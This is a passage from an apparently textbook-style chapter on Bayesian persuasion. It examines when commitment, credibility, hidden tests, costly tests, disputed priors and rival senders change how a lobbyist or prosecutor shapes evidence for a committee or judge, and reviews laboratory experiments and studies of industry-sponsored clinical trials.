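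Akkar's theorem covers only simultaneous votes, and whether a sequential procedure could do better against a lobbyist is still open. Two papers from October 2026 design sequential procedures, but neither includes a lobbyist. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* treats votes as noisy evidence that arrives over time and looks for the best rule for when to stop and decide. In *Conference Design for Consensus under KL Acceptance*, a planner announces who will mediate, the order in which members will take part and what reimbursement they will receive, all before the members choose their research.

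A committee with one decider is also easier to bribe, because an outsider with money has only one person to win over. Akkar's lobbyist can offer only evidence, but *A Capture Theory of Committees* studies experts whom an outsider can pay. Its remedy is to give several members decisive votes. Requiring members to justify a "yes" with a laborious written report also helps, because the outsider then has to offer larger bribes.

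## Checking the assumptions before relying on the result

Akkar's model assumes that the lobbyist, like every sender so far, runs the test he announced and lets the committee see its true result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption by citing settings where something outside the model enforces it.

Courts are the main example. In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the United States Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process if he fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. He already wants to report evidence against the accused, so duty and self-interest together lead him to disclose everything. But the ruling also weakens his control over what the judge learns. If an unexpected witness comes forward, the prosecutor has to report the testimony even though he didn't plan for it. If his test left the judge's probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, just enough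 to convict, any testimony that helps the defendant will prevent a conviction.

Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its sponsor registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. Drug companies must also submit their trial designs in advance to the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, and departing from the design makes the study invalid. In other cases the receiver watches the test herself, as with a public taste test, or the sender sticks to fixed rules to protect his reputation. A committee that receives a lobbyist's study can check whether the design was recorded before the data were collected, and whether anyone outside the lobbyist's control holds the results.

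A contract can sometimes replace a legal duty. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) finds that a sender who can make binding promises of payment and randomise them in private can do as well as in a comparable persuasion model. This result does not help a lobbyist who is not allowed to pay the people he is trying to persuade.

### When the sender can rewrite the result

A laboratory that depends on its client may publish the true result most of the time and whatever the client wants the rest of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this with the sender's credibility, the probability that the report follows the announced design. When it doesn't, the sender learns the state and releases any message he likes. The receiver can't tell which happened.

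Suppose the prosecutor's credibility is 0.8. In the one case in five that he can rewrite, he always reports "guilty", which incriminates 14 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge still convicts as long as no more than 30 innocent people draw a "guilty" report, so the announced test may incriminate only 16 of the other 56. For other levels of credibility, the numbers per 100 defendants are:

| Credibility | Innocent people incriminated by rewriting | Innocent people incriminated by the announced test | Convictions |
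| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 2 | 60 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

The prosecutor loses nothing as long as his credibility is at least 4/7, because he can make up for the rewriting by announcing a stricter test. At 4/7 the announced test is already perfect, so below that no test can make a "guilty" report convincing, and convictions drop from 60 to none. Lipnowski and colleagues call this a collapse of trust. They prove that it happens at some prior and some level of credibility whenever commitment benefits the sender, but rarely when credibility is just short of full.

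Under a stricter voting rule, persuasion collapses at a higher level of credibility. On the committee with thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, the lobbyist needs a credibility of at least 0.57 to win one vote, 0.71 to win two and 0.86 to win all three. Suppose his credibility is 0.8 and the rule is unanimity. Even if he announces a perfect test, 14 bad proposals get favourable reports along with the 30 good ones. The committee's belief after a favourable report is then only 0.68, so nothing passes and every member's payoff is zero. Under simple majority, the members still get the same payoffs as with a fully credible lobbyist. The most lenient member gains under that rule, so he now prefers it to unanimity.

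The lobbyist's imperfect credibility matters less when the decision-maker can investigate for herself. Suppose the analyst from Akkar's committee decides alone and the lobbyist's credibility is 0.9. A favourable result from a perfect announced test raises her belief that the proposal is good to 0.81, short of the 0.88 at which she approves without further research. She then does some research of her own and approves 33.6 proposals in 100, compared with 34.1 if the lobbyist were fully credible.

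In the courtroom, lower credibility never helps the judge, who reaches 70 correct verdicts in every row of the table. But it can help a receiver with more than two options. Lipnowski and colleagues show this with a head of state who commissions a report on the economy from the central bank and wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The firm can make a large investment of 2, a small investment of 1, or none. In a good economy, it earns 1 from a large investment and 3/4 from a small one. In a bad economy, it loses 1 from a large investment and 1/4 from a small one. It therefore makes the large investment if it puts the probability of a good economy at 3/4 or more, none if it puts it below 1/4, and the small investment otherwise. Before the report, it puts this probability at 1/2.

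| Bank's credibility | Best report for the leader | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Leaves the firm at 1/4 or 3/4 | 1.5 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | Reveals the state | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| Below 2/3 | None | 1 | 1/4 |

With a fully credible bank, the leader keeps the bad news vague, because a firm that sees a 1/4 chance of a good economy still makes a small investment. The firm earns no more than it would without a report. At a credibility of 2/3, the leader can rewrite a third of the reports, so a "good" report convinces the firm only if the bank's unaltered reports reveal a bad economy outright. The firm then gains because it learns when not to invest at all.

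A receiver who sees many reports from one source can look for rewriting by comparing how often each result appears with how often the announced test would produce it. At a credibility of 0.8, the prosecutor's announced test on its own would produce "guilty" for 50 defendants in 100, but the judge would see 60 "guilty" reports.

### Tests that nobody else sees

Kamenica and Gentzkow let the sender withhold findings as long as the receiver knows which test he ran. A drug company that can run several trials in private and submit the best one doesn't meet that condition. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study such a sender, who can run a random number of tests and is the only one who knows that number. He designs the tests, sees the results and discloses whichever he likes, but he can't forge any.

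He can often still get the full commitment payoff. Suppose everyone knows that the prosecutor can run exactly two tests. He designs one that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for about 24 percent of innocent ones, runs it twice, and shows the judge a "guilty" result if he gets one. An innocent defendant then faces a 3/7 chance of a "guilty" report, the same as under the original test. Taken at face value, that result would put the probability of guilt at 0.64. The judge discounts it to 0.5 because she knows he would have hidden an "innocent" result from the other run.

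A judge who thought the prosecutor had run only one test would believe the 0.64 and be too confident. One warning sign of unreported tests is evidence stronger than the prosecutor needed. If he has to reach only 0.5, he has little reason to run a stricter test unless he had more than one try. Registered trials that never report a result are another warning sign.

Arieli and Stewart's main theorem requires that the sender can always run at least one test. It also requires a punishing action, one that the receiver could reasonably take and that the sender never prefers to what he gets under commitment. If the sender cares only about the receiver's action, as the prosecutor does, a punishing action always exists.

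The requirement of at least one test matters more in the courtroom. If the prosecutor sometimes can't test at all, he can hide a bad result by staying silent, as if he had no test. The judge must therefore acquit when the prosecutor is silent, even though some untested defendants are guilty. Arieli and Stewart show that the prosecutor can no longer get the full payoff if, in at least one state, the chance of having no test is higher than the chance that the commitment solution ends in his worst outcome. The original test never leads the judge to acquit a guilty defendant, so any positive chance of having no test is too high. But the loss is small, since a prosecutor who can't test in 10 cases out of 100 gets 54 convictions instead of 60.

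Hidden tests are a bigger problem when an unfavourable public result leaves the truth uncertain. The prosecutor's "innocent" result proves innocence, so no genuine evidence could later prove guilt. The central bank's unfavourable report leaves a 1/4 chance that the economy is good. The leader can therefore secretly commission another study and publish it only if it proves that the economy is good, and the firm can't reasonably ignore proof. The main theorem avoids this problem by allowing the receiver to hold any belief after unexpected evidence, even one that the evidence contradicts. If she has to believe proof, the theorem needs a further condition, which the courtroom example meets but the central bank example doesn't.

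Dai and colleagues find a similar condition for a sender who runs one public test and may also run hidden ones. He can't get his commitment payoff if he would gain from selective disclosure after his best public test and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many more tests the sender can run. A committee that suspects hidden tests should therefore ask for a design whose unfavourable result would be conclusive.

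Rules about proof can partly replace commitment. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, lets the sender choose his test in secret but limits what he can claim afterwards. Suppose the prosecutor can obtain a certificate whenever his evidence puts the probability of guilt at c or higher. The judge will treat every certificate as showing exactly c. If she believed it showed more, he could secretly loosen the test and collect certificates more often. The standard then determines the outcome:

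| Lowest probability of guilt that earns a certificate | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 80 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 |

Escudé proves that the best standard for a receiver who values information is to certify only what is completely certain. A judge who can't keep a promise to demand proof can therefore rely on a certifier who uses that standard.

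Being able to prove more helps the sender in much the same way as having more commitment power. In Escudé's example, the prior is 1/4, and the sender gets a payoff of 1 if the receiver's belief reaches 0.4 and 3 if it reaches 0.8. With full commitment, his expected payoff is 0.94. If he can prove only that the probability is at least 0.5, it is 0.5. If he can also prove that the probability is at least 0.9, his expected payoff rises to 0.83.

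Some experiments need no commitment. Arieli and Stewart cite a result of Titova and Zhang about a sender who already knows the state, can prove true statements and cares only about the receiver's action. He gets the full commitment payoff if some best experiment involves no randomness and he wouldn't gain by revealing the state. The product trial that told consumers only whether their value was above 0.2 meets both conditions. A firm that knew each consumer's value could instead prove that it was above 0.2. The prosecutor's test doesn't qualify, because it involves randomness.

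### When the receiver breaks ties against the sender

So far we have assumed that the judge convicts whenever she is indifferent, and earlier a slightly stricter test made this assumption harmless. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows when that remedy fails. In its example, the judge can convict in two ways, with life imprisonment or the death penalty, and she regards them as equally good whatever the evidence. The prosecutor's payoff is 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence, which he considers immoral.

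At a prior of 0.3, the original test gives the prosecutor an expected payoff of 0.6 if the judge chooses life imprisonment and −0.6 if she chooses death. The judge is indifferent between the two sentences, and stronger evidence can't change that, so a prosecutor who expects death sentences will run no test. A lobbyist could have the same problem if committee members can attach a condition to their approval that makes no difference to them but would ruin the project for him.

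Exact ties of this kind are rare. With finitely many states and actions, the sender gets the same payoff in every equilibrium if each action is the receiver's only best choice at some belief, and almost all payoffs meet this condition. Lipnowski and colleagues add that, under the same conditions, a sender who cares only about the receiver's action keeps nearly all of his payoff in every equilibrium when his credibility is slightly below 1.

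### Tests that cost the sender money

The basic model makes the simplifying assumption that tests are free. *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) drops this assumption in the prosecutor example. The prosecutor now pays k times the expected fall in entropy, measured for an observer who starts with a belief of 0.5. The concave closure still gives the answer once he subtracts the cost of producing each belief from his payoff at that belief.

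Gentzkow and Kamenica calculate that a price of 2 reduces convictions from 60 to 43 percent. The judge's probability of guilt ends at 0.5 or 0.15 instead of 0.5 or 0, because conclusive proof of innocence has become too expensive. About nine of the 30 guilty defendants now go free. At a price of 10, the prosecutor runs no test. The judge reaches 70 correct verdicts out of 100 at every price, though Gentzkow and Kamenica construct another case in which higher costs help the receiver by leading the sender to reveal something about a question he would otherwise have stayed silent on.

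The argument for strict voting rules assumes that the lobbyist responds to a stricter rule with better evidence, and it is weaker when tests are costly. Suppose any test costs him 45% of what an approval is worth to him. On the committee with thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, a test gives him a 50% chance of approval under simple majority, so he commissions it. Under unanimity the chance is only 40%, so he doesn't commission a test and no good proposal passes. The most lenient member then loses her gain of 5 under simple majority. A committee that adopts a stricter rule should watch whether sponsors send it better studies or stop sending them.

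### What the sender already knows

A lobbyist has usually done some research before he proposes a public test, so his choice of test may reveal what he found. Suppose the prosecutor has read a police file that the judge hasn't seen. The probability of guilt is 0.5 if the file is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. Half of all files are strong and half are weak, so the judge initially believes the probability of guilt is 0.3.

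If prosecutors choose the original test whatever the file contains, the judge learns nothing from their choice and convicts 60 percent of defendants. The rate is 71 percent when the file is strong and 49 percent when it is weak. A prosecutor can't improve on this with a softer test. Softer tests incriminate more innocent people, so they appeal most to a prosecutor with a weak file, and the judge would take the choice of such a test as a sign that the file was weak.

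The same suspicion can also force the prosecutor to use a harder test than he would like. If the judge expects a test that incriminates only one innocent defendant in nine, asking for a softer one would again suggest a weak file. Convictions then fall to about 38 percent, and the judge reaches the correct verdict in 92 percent of cases instead of 70 percent. Many tests between these two are also possible in equilibrium, so the prosecutor can no longer simply pick the one he prefers.

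*Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang, 2024) extends this problem by making the sender pay separate costs for gathering good and bad news. In a drug trial, bad news may cost more because the company has to treat the patients who don't recover. For a start-up building a prototype, good news may cost more if engineers earn a bonus for each feature that works.

If good news is not too expensive compared with bad news, confident senders choose harder tests than less confident ones, and the choice reveals exactly what each sender knows. To stop less confident senders from imitating him, every sender except the least confident runs a more informative test than he would if his private information were public. The receiver learns more than she would without the sender's private information.

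If good news is much more expensive than bad news, a hard test costs a confident sender the most, because he expects to find a lot of good news. Senders with different information may then all choose the same test, and in some of these equilibria it is less informative than the one an uninformed sender would run. Jiang sees this as a reason why receivers pay for their own experts and technical checks. A soft test is therefore more suspicious when a harder one would have cost a confident sender little extra.

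### A prior that the sender doesn't know

The prosecutor needs the judge's prior to calculate how many innocent people his test may incriminate. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all tried to maximise convictions, half of the people convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, so the prior is 20 percent. If they all tried to minimise convictions, everyone convicted was guilty and so were half of those acquitted, so the prior is 70 percent. Any prior between the two is consistent with the 40 percent conviction rate.

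The safest plan is to design the test for a prior of 0.2. This test incriminates every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones, and it guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40 percent. If the true prior is 0.3, it produces 47.5 convictions per 100 defendants, 12.5 fewer than the best test would. It is far worse for the prosecutor to design the test for 0.3 when the true prior is 0.2, because a "guilty" result then raises the judge's probability of guilt only to 0.37 and she convicts nobody.

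With two actions and more than two states, the record no longer determines a single worst prior. Rosenthal shows that no test then guarantees the past success rate, so the sender always benefits from learning more about the prior. An unexpected run of rejections after favourable results is the obvious sign that he has the prior wrong.

A sender who persuades many times can learn from such rejections. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) describes an earlier method that first estimates the prior, then adjusts the best test for that estimate so that it also works at nearby priors. The total loss from not knowing the prior grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Nobody yet knows whether the loss can grow this slowly when the receiver also updates her beliefs with an unknown bias.

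### A prior that the two sides dispute

The sender and receiver may also have different priors and know each other's. Alonso and Câmara studied this case, and Gentzkow and Kamenica take from their work a rule for converting one person's posterior into another's. With two states, the ratio between the two people's odds stays the same after any result. If the judge starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt and the prosecutor with 0.5, her odds of guilt are 3 to 7 and his are even, so his odds are always 7/3 times hers. When a "guilty" result raises her probability to 0.5, his rises to 0.7.

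After converting the beliefs, the sender can therefore still plot his payoff against the receiver's belief and take the concave closure. In the courtroom, the best test stays the same because only the judge's belief limits it, but the prosecutor expects it to succeed in 71 percent of cases instead of 60.

Disagreement matters more when the receiver's response is gradual. Suppose the judge sets a sentence equal to her belief that the defendant is guilty. If she and the prosecutor both start at 0.3, no experiment changes the average sentence he expects. If he starts at 0.5 and she starts at 0.3, he expects a perfect test to raise the average from 0.3 to 0.5, because he thinks she underestimates how many defendants are guilty. If he starts at 0.1, he expects the test to lower the average to 0.1, so he prefers not to run one. A sender may therefore push for full disclosure simply because he expects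 the evidence to support his view.

On a committee facing two states, different priors have the same effect as different thresholds. A member with a prior of 0.2 and an approval threshold of 0.5 votes like a member with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of about 0.63. The earlier formulas for voting rules still apply after converting differences in priors into differences in thresholds. Asking members for their beliefs before the test would show whether this conversion is necessary.

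### More than one sender

Suppose a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal can also run public tests. Each side can add to what the judge learns but can't remove what the other has revealed. If the prosecutor's test leaves her believing that the probability of guilt is 0.5, the defence gains from any further test that might lower it. More generally, the defence wants another test whenever she would convict without being certain of guilt, and the prosecutor wants one whenever she would acquit without being certain of innocence. Both sides are therefore willing to stop only once she knows the truth, so she convicts exactly the 30 guilty defendants.

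An opponent can therefore help the committee with three thresholds more than unanimity does, since unanimity gives the members only part of the benefit of full disclosure. But this depends on what the opponent wants and can do. A second prosecutor may not change anything. Neither prosecutor wants to add to the original test, so 60 convictions remains an equilibrium. Full disclosure by both is also an equilibrium, because neither can undo the other's disclosure, though both would rather avoid it.

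An opponent with limited means brings out only part of the truth. Suppose the defence can respond to the prosecutor's evidence with a single test that is right 80 percent of the time. The prosecutor then aims to raise the judge's probability of guilt to 0.8, because a test result favouring the defence would lower it only to 0.5, and she would still convict. He gets 37.5 convictions, including 7.5 of innocent people. A committee that hopes to benefit from competition should check that the other side has an interest in defeating the proposal and the money to test it.

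Competing senders may each be promoting a different proposal rather than arguing opposite sides of one question. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies this case, in which each sender reveals information about their own proposal and a receiver chooses one. As the number of senders grows, each discloses more, and in the limit they all disclose everything.

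## Comparing the theory with what people do

Outside the laboratory it is hard to tell whether anyone designs evidence as the theory predicts, because an observer rarely knows what the sender already knew, which tests he could have run or what the receiver wanted. Experimenters avoid these problems by using a guessing game based on the courtroom example. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds more blue balls than red ones, with red standing for guilt. The sender chooses a test of the ball's colour, and the receiver then guesses the colour. She earns money if she is right, and he earns money whenever she guesses red.

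Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, ran a large experiment of this kind with 384 students at New York University. Their urn held one red ball and two blue ones. For each colour, the sender chose how often to send "red", "blue" or a blank message, and the receiver saw this plan. The sender's best plan is to send "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones, so the receiver guesses red two times in three. Students kept the same role for 25 rounds and changed partners after each one. The analysis uses the last ten rounds.

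The experiment had six versions. In some, the sender could secretly change his plan after seeing the ball, and the message followed the announced plan with a probability of 20 or 80 percent. This probability is the sender's credibility, as in Lipnowski and colleagues' model. In half of the versions, messages were verifiable, so the sender could send a blank message but could not call a blue ball red.

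To measure how much senders revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they always reveal the colour. With full commitment, the sender's best plan gives 0.5.

| Messages | Credibility | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
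| Can be false | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Can be false | 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Can be false | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable | 20% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Verifiable | 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Verifiable | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment had opposite effects under the two rules, as the theory predicts. Senders who could lie used it to make their messages believable, while those who could only stay silent used it to send blanks in place of some good news, so that a blank would sometimes persuade the receiver to guess red. The changes were only 68 percent of the predicted size in the first case and 26 percent in the second. The theory also predicts that messages will be equally informative under both rules with full commitment, but verifiable messages were far more informative.

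Fréchette and colleagues trace much of this gap to a mistake they call commitment blindness. Some senders chose their public plan as if they had no commitment at all. When messages could be false and credibility was 80 percent, 46 percent of strategies were close to the optimum, but another 30 percent sent "red" whatever the colour of the ball. A prosecutor who made this mistake would announce a test that incriminates everybody, and a rational judge would ignore it. When messages were verifiable, the same mistake led senders to disclose everything, as a third of the strategies did.

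When messages could be false, senders were less informative than predicted. A dislike of lying can't explain this gap, because it would have made them more informative. A statistical model that combines the observed types of sender with random errors reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap. The experiment can't show why the blind senders behaved as they did. They may have misunderstood what commitment meant or expected receivers to believe anything.

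### Simpler choices and more practice

Senders come closer to the optimum when they have only a few tests to choose from. In *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, Nguyen (2017) gave each sender two red cards and three blue ones to put into red or blue envelopes. The receiver saw how the sender had filled them, then guessed the colour of the card in one envelope the computer had picked.

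In pilot sessions with six strategies and 16 paid rounds, the senders' choices looked random. Nguyen then cut the strategies to four, raised the paid rounds to 80 and showed senders each strategy's average earnings. In these sessions, which had 84 participants, the share of senders choosing the best strategy rose to about 70 percent by the end. Most people can therefore learn to persuade, but Nguyen changed three things at once, so the comparison with the pilot doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice.

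*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) used the same prior as the courtroom example, with a box of three red balls and seven blue ones. The sender chose between a perfect test, no test, and a partial test that reported "red" for every red ball and for 20 percent of the blue ones. The partial test is the sender's best choice because it reports "red" 44 percent of the time, and a "red" result leaves the receiver 68 percent sure that the ball is red.

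In the single-sender sessions, with 92 participants, senders chose the partial test 66 percent of the time over 30 rounds. The share was already above 60 percent in the first ten rounds and reached 70 percent in the last ten, so experience changed their choices only a little. They chose the perfect test about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that most senders prefer a slanted test to an honest one, but it offered only one slanted test, so it can't show whether they would have found the right amount of slant themselves.

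Senders may do better with evidence than with money. In *Incentives or Persuasion?* (2019), Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov compared the two and found that persuasion was more successful. Receivers seemed to demand more when senders offered payment. On average, senders' choices were close to the theoretical optimum, but Fréchette and colleagues point out that the task already had some features of the optimum built in.

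### How much evidence receivers demand

Real receivers respond more gradually than the model's receiver, who switches at a single threshold. In a version of the New York experiment with full commitment and only two messages, Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the probability of red given the evidence was at least 0.5, and 11 percent when it was below 0.5. Some receivers still guessed blue when the evidence for red was close to conclusive.

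The wording of the message also affected participants' guesses, though in theory it shouldn't have. When the message implied that the ball was probably red, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" but only 38 percent if it was "blue".

Much of the gradual response comes from differences between people. Nearly nine in ten receivers made at least four fifths of their guesses as if they were applying a fixed personal threshold. Only a quarter had a threshold within five percentage points of the one a perfect user of Bayes' rule would have had. Others demanded stronger evidence than they needed or accepted evidence that was too weak.

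Receivers made fewer mistakes in the simpler experiments. Their guesses matched the theory's predictions in 91 percent of Nguyen's rounds. Wu and Ye's receivers followed a "red" result from the partial test 86 percent of the time overall and 83 percent in the last ten rounds, so practice did not make them more willing to follow it.

Some receivers may deliberately refuse to follow the sender's advice. Wu and Ye report that receivers in an experiment by Au and Li, *Bayesian Persuasion and Reciprocity Concern* (2018), responded less to the evidence than the theory predicts, and that reciprocity can explain why. A receiver who thinks the sender has told her too little sees him as unkind and punishes him by ignoring his advice.

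In theory, the prosecutor's best test leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. She loses nothing by acquitting to punish the prosecutor, so even slight resentment is enough to make her do it. At a belief of 0.68, by contrast, acquitting out of resentment would lower her chance of a correct verdict from 68 to 32 percent. But reciprocity can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for receivers who accept evidence that is too weak, or for those who reject nearly conclusive evidence even though the sender was generous to provide it.

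### Designing a test for receivers who may refuse

If the judge refuses to convict when she is exactly indifferent, the prosecutor loses almost nothing, because he can fine-tune his test. A sender with only a few tests to choose from loses more. In Nguyen's experiment, a sender who puts both red cards and two of the blue ones into red envelopes shows the receiver a red envelope 80 percent of the time, and seeing it leaves her exactly indifferent. If he puts only one blue card with the red ones, she sees a red envelope 60 percent of the time but is then two-thirds sure that the card is red.

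If she guesses red with probability p when indifferent, the first plan succeeds with probability 0.8p and the second with probability 0.6. A sender who expects p to be below 0.75 should therefore give up the theoretical optimum and use the second plan, which lowers his chance of success from the 80 percent the theory predicts to 60 percent.

When receivers have different thresholds, the sender has to weigh how often he gets a favourable result against how many people it will convince. Suppose an unfavourable result leaves the receiver certain that she should reject, and let a(μ) be the probability that she approves at belief μ. The overall chance of approval is then

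(μ₀/μ) × a(μ).

He should choose the μ at which a(μ)/μ is largest, as the school does when it chooses between two grades.

For example, suppose judges' thresholds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.7. A prosecutor who aims for a belief of 0.5 gets a "guilty" result for 60 defendants in 100, but only a third of judges find it sufficient, so he gets 20 convictions. If he aims for 0.7, he gets a "guilty" result for only 43 defendants, but every judge finds it sufficient, so he gets 43 convictions. Uncertainty about the threshold can therefore lead a sender to design his test for the most sceptical receiver he might face.

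The receivers in New York had a milder effect. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that, with full commitment and messages that can be false, the sender's best reply to these receivers' actual behaviour would have produced a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. The sender would send "red" for about 37 percent of the blue balls instead of half, so a "red" message would raise the receiver's belief that the ball is red to about 0.57. In the courtroom, a test aimed at that belief would incriminate about 22 innocent defendants instead of 30. The sender still earned more from partial disclosure than from full disclosure, and least from silence.

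The case for strict voting rules depends on senders giving better evidence to people who are harder to convince. In another version, with 72 participants, Fréchette and colleagues paid receivers less for correctly guessing red, so that they needed to be 75 percent sure the ball was red before guessing it, instead of 50 percent. The measure of information here is how much higher the receiver's average belief in red should be when the ball is red than when it is blue. The theory predicted that this gap would grow from 0.25 to 0.63, but it grew from 0.30 to 0.42, about a third of the predicted increase. Many senders adjusted well, but a smaller group kept using tests that suited the 50 percent threshold and would not convince a rational receiver who needed to be 75 percent sure.

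### Rivals and groups

With two perfectly rational opponents, the first sender in Wu and Ye's game should use the perfect test, which discloses everything. The second sender, who earns money when the receiver guesses blue, sees the first result and can respond with a test slanted the other way. If the first sender uses his partial test, his chance of success should fall to 24 percent after this response, compared with 30 percent if he uses the perfect test.

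In sessions with 105 participants, the partial test remained the first sender's most common choice, although he used it 18 percentage points less often than a sender without a rival. His use of the perfect test rose by 10 points, which could be due to chance. He had little reason to switch, because the two tests earned him the same in practice. After a "red" result from the partial test, the rival chose the best response only 56 percent of the time, and receivers made mistakes too.

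The receivers still benefited, guessing correctly 93 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent when there was only one sender. Nearly three quarters of the additional information came from the rival's tests, and the rest came from better tests by the first sender. A committee that invites an opponent to testify should therefore expect to learn more from the opponent's evidence than from any improvement in the lobbyist's.

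Opponents may also keep paying for evidence longer than they should. In *Information gatekeepers* (2012), Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey let two adversaries buy public information to influence a decision-maker. Participants made the wrong choice only 15 percent of the time, but the error rate was 39 percent for buying too much and 8 percent for buying too little. As predicted, they bought more when their own costs were low and when their opponent's were high. They showed little sign of learning over 40 matches.

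None of these experiments tests a sender facing a voting committee, but their error rates suggest a problem with unanimity. Suppose three members each accept a favourable result as often as Wu and Ye's receivers did, and err independently. A proposal with a favourable result would then pass 95 percent of the time under simple majority and 63 percent under unanimity. In the model, a stricter rule blocks only bad proposals, whereas with these error rates unanimity would also block more than a third of the good ones. Stronger evidence would help, but even after a perfect test the receivers guessed red only 96 percent of the time, so all three members would accept about 89 percent of the time.

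*Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) tests public and private messages on two receivers, who decide whether to invest rather than how to vote. Investing pays only in a good state. In one version, each receiver gains more from investing if the other also invests, and a public message should work best. In the other version, each gains less if the other invests, and private messages should work best because they can lead one receiver to invest and the other not to.

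Public messages did outperform private ones in the first version, by more than the theory predicts. In the second, private messages did no better than public ones. Ziegler gives two reasons. Receivers behaved more erratically when they had to guess what the other had been told, and they became less willing to invest after a private message had misled them but not the other receiver. They did not become less willing after a public message had misled them both.

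Receivers in Ziegler's experiment followed recommendations 78 to 90 percent of the time when the theory predicts that they will, depending on how aggressively the design favoured the sender. The private scheme for a three-member committee works only if members depart from their recommendations in no more than about one vote in 40. Ziegler's receivers were deciding whether to invest, not how to vote, and some of their refusals were probably deliberate, but the scheme would fail if committee members behaved at all like them.

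In a second experiment, participants took the sender's role. They chose public messages in 55 percent of rounds, and more often when the receivers gained from acting together. The typical sender picked the design that was theoretically best for him, and those who didn't tended to choose one that was too aggressive. They knew that aggressive designs would put receivers off, but underestimated how much.

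### Do sponsored studies favour their sponsors?

A drug company has statisticians, years of practice and far more money at stake than a student in a laboratory, so it may come closer to the optimal test. It may also have ways to influence a trial that the basic model leaves out. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023) tested one of these in the laboratory. A researcher could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and an evaluator who knew this was possible decided whether to approve. Researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but evaluators departed from it significantly. Researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

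*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, is a standard source on how the results of real trials vary with funding. Studies of drugs and medical devices were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked if industry had sponsored them, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Their conclusions matched their own results less often, but this would not mislead a rational receiver who read the results.

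A higher rate of favourable results doesn't reveal what the sponsor did to get them. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 products are good. It can reach a rate of 60 percent in three quite different ways:

| What the company does | Results published | Favourable results | Good products among the favourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests all 100 with the prosecutor's slanted test | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Tests all 100 perfectly and hides 50 of the 70 bad results | 50 | 30 | 30 |
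| Drops 50 bad products early and tests the rest perfectly | 50 | 30 | 30 |

We could detect the slanted test from later experience with the products, because half of those that passed would turn out to be failures. But we could not use that experience to distinguish the company that hides results from the one that drops bad products early. We would need a record of every trial the company started.

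*P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) studies trial results reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry. It covers phase II trials, which give an early indication of whether a drug works, and the larger phase III trials on which regulators mainly rely. A result counts as statistically significant if one at least as strong would occur less than 5 percent of the time when the drug has no effect. If companies adjusted their analyses until the results passed this test, many results should pass only narrowly.

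Adda and colleagues find no such bunching overall, but they find a jump at the significance threshold in the phase III results of small companies. Phase III trials also produce significant results more often than phase II trials. The researchers follow drugs from one phase to the next and show that companies are more likely to continue after a good early result. This selection explains almost all of the difference between the phases for large companies, but only part of it for small ones.

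The method can detect selective continuation and suspicious results near the 5 percent significance threshold, but not bias that a company built into the trial's design. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, report the result honestly, and leave no unusual pattern near the threshold. The method also can't assess results that a company never reports.

Comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors rules out the possibility that companies just test better products. Oostrom (2024) makes this comparison for psychiatric drugs in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*. A drug looks more effective when its manufacturer pays for the trial than when the same drugs are compared without the manufacturer's involvement. Recorded differences in trial design and enrolled patients explain little of this gap, which shrank as preregistration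 requirements took effect. For these drugs, hidden results therefore seem a better explanation than slanted tests, although the designs could still be slanted in ways the trial reports don't record.
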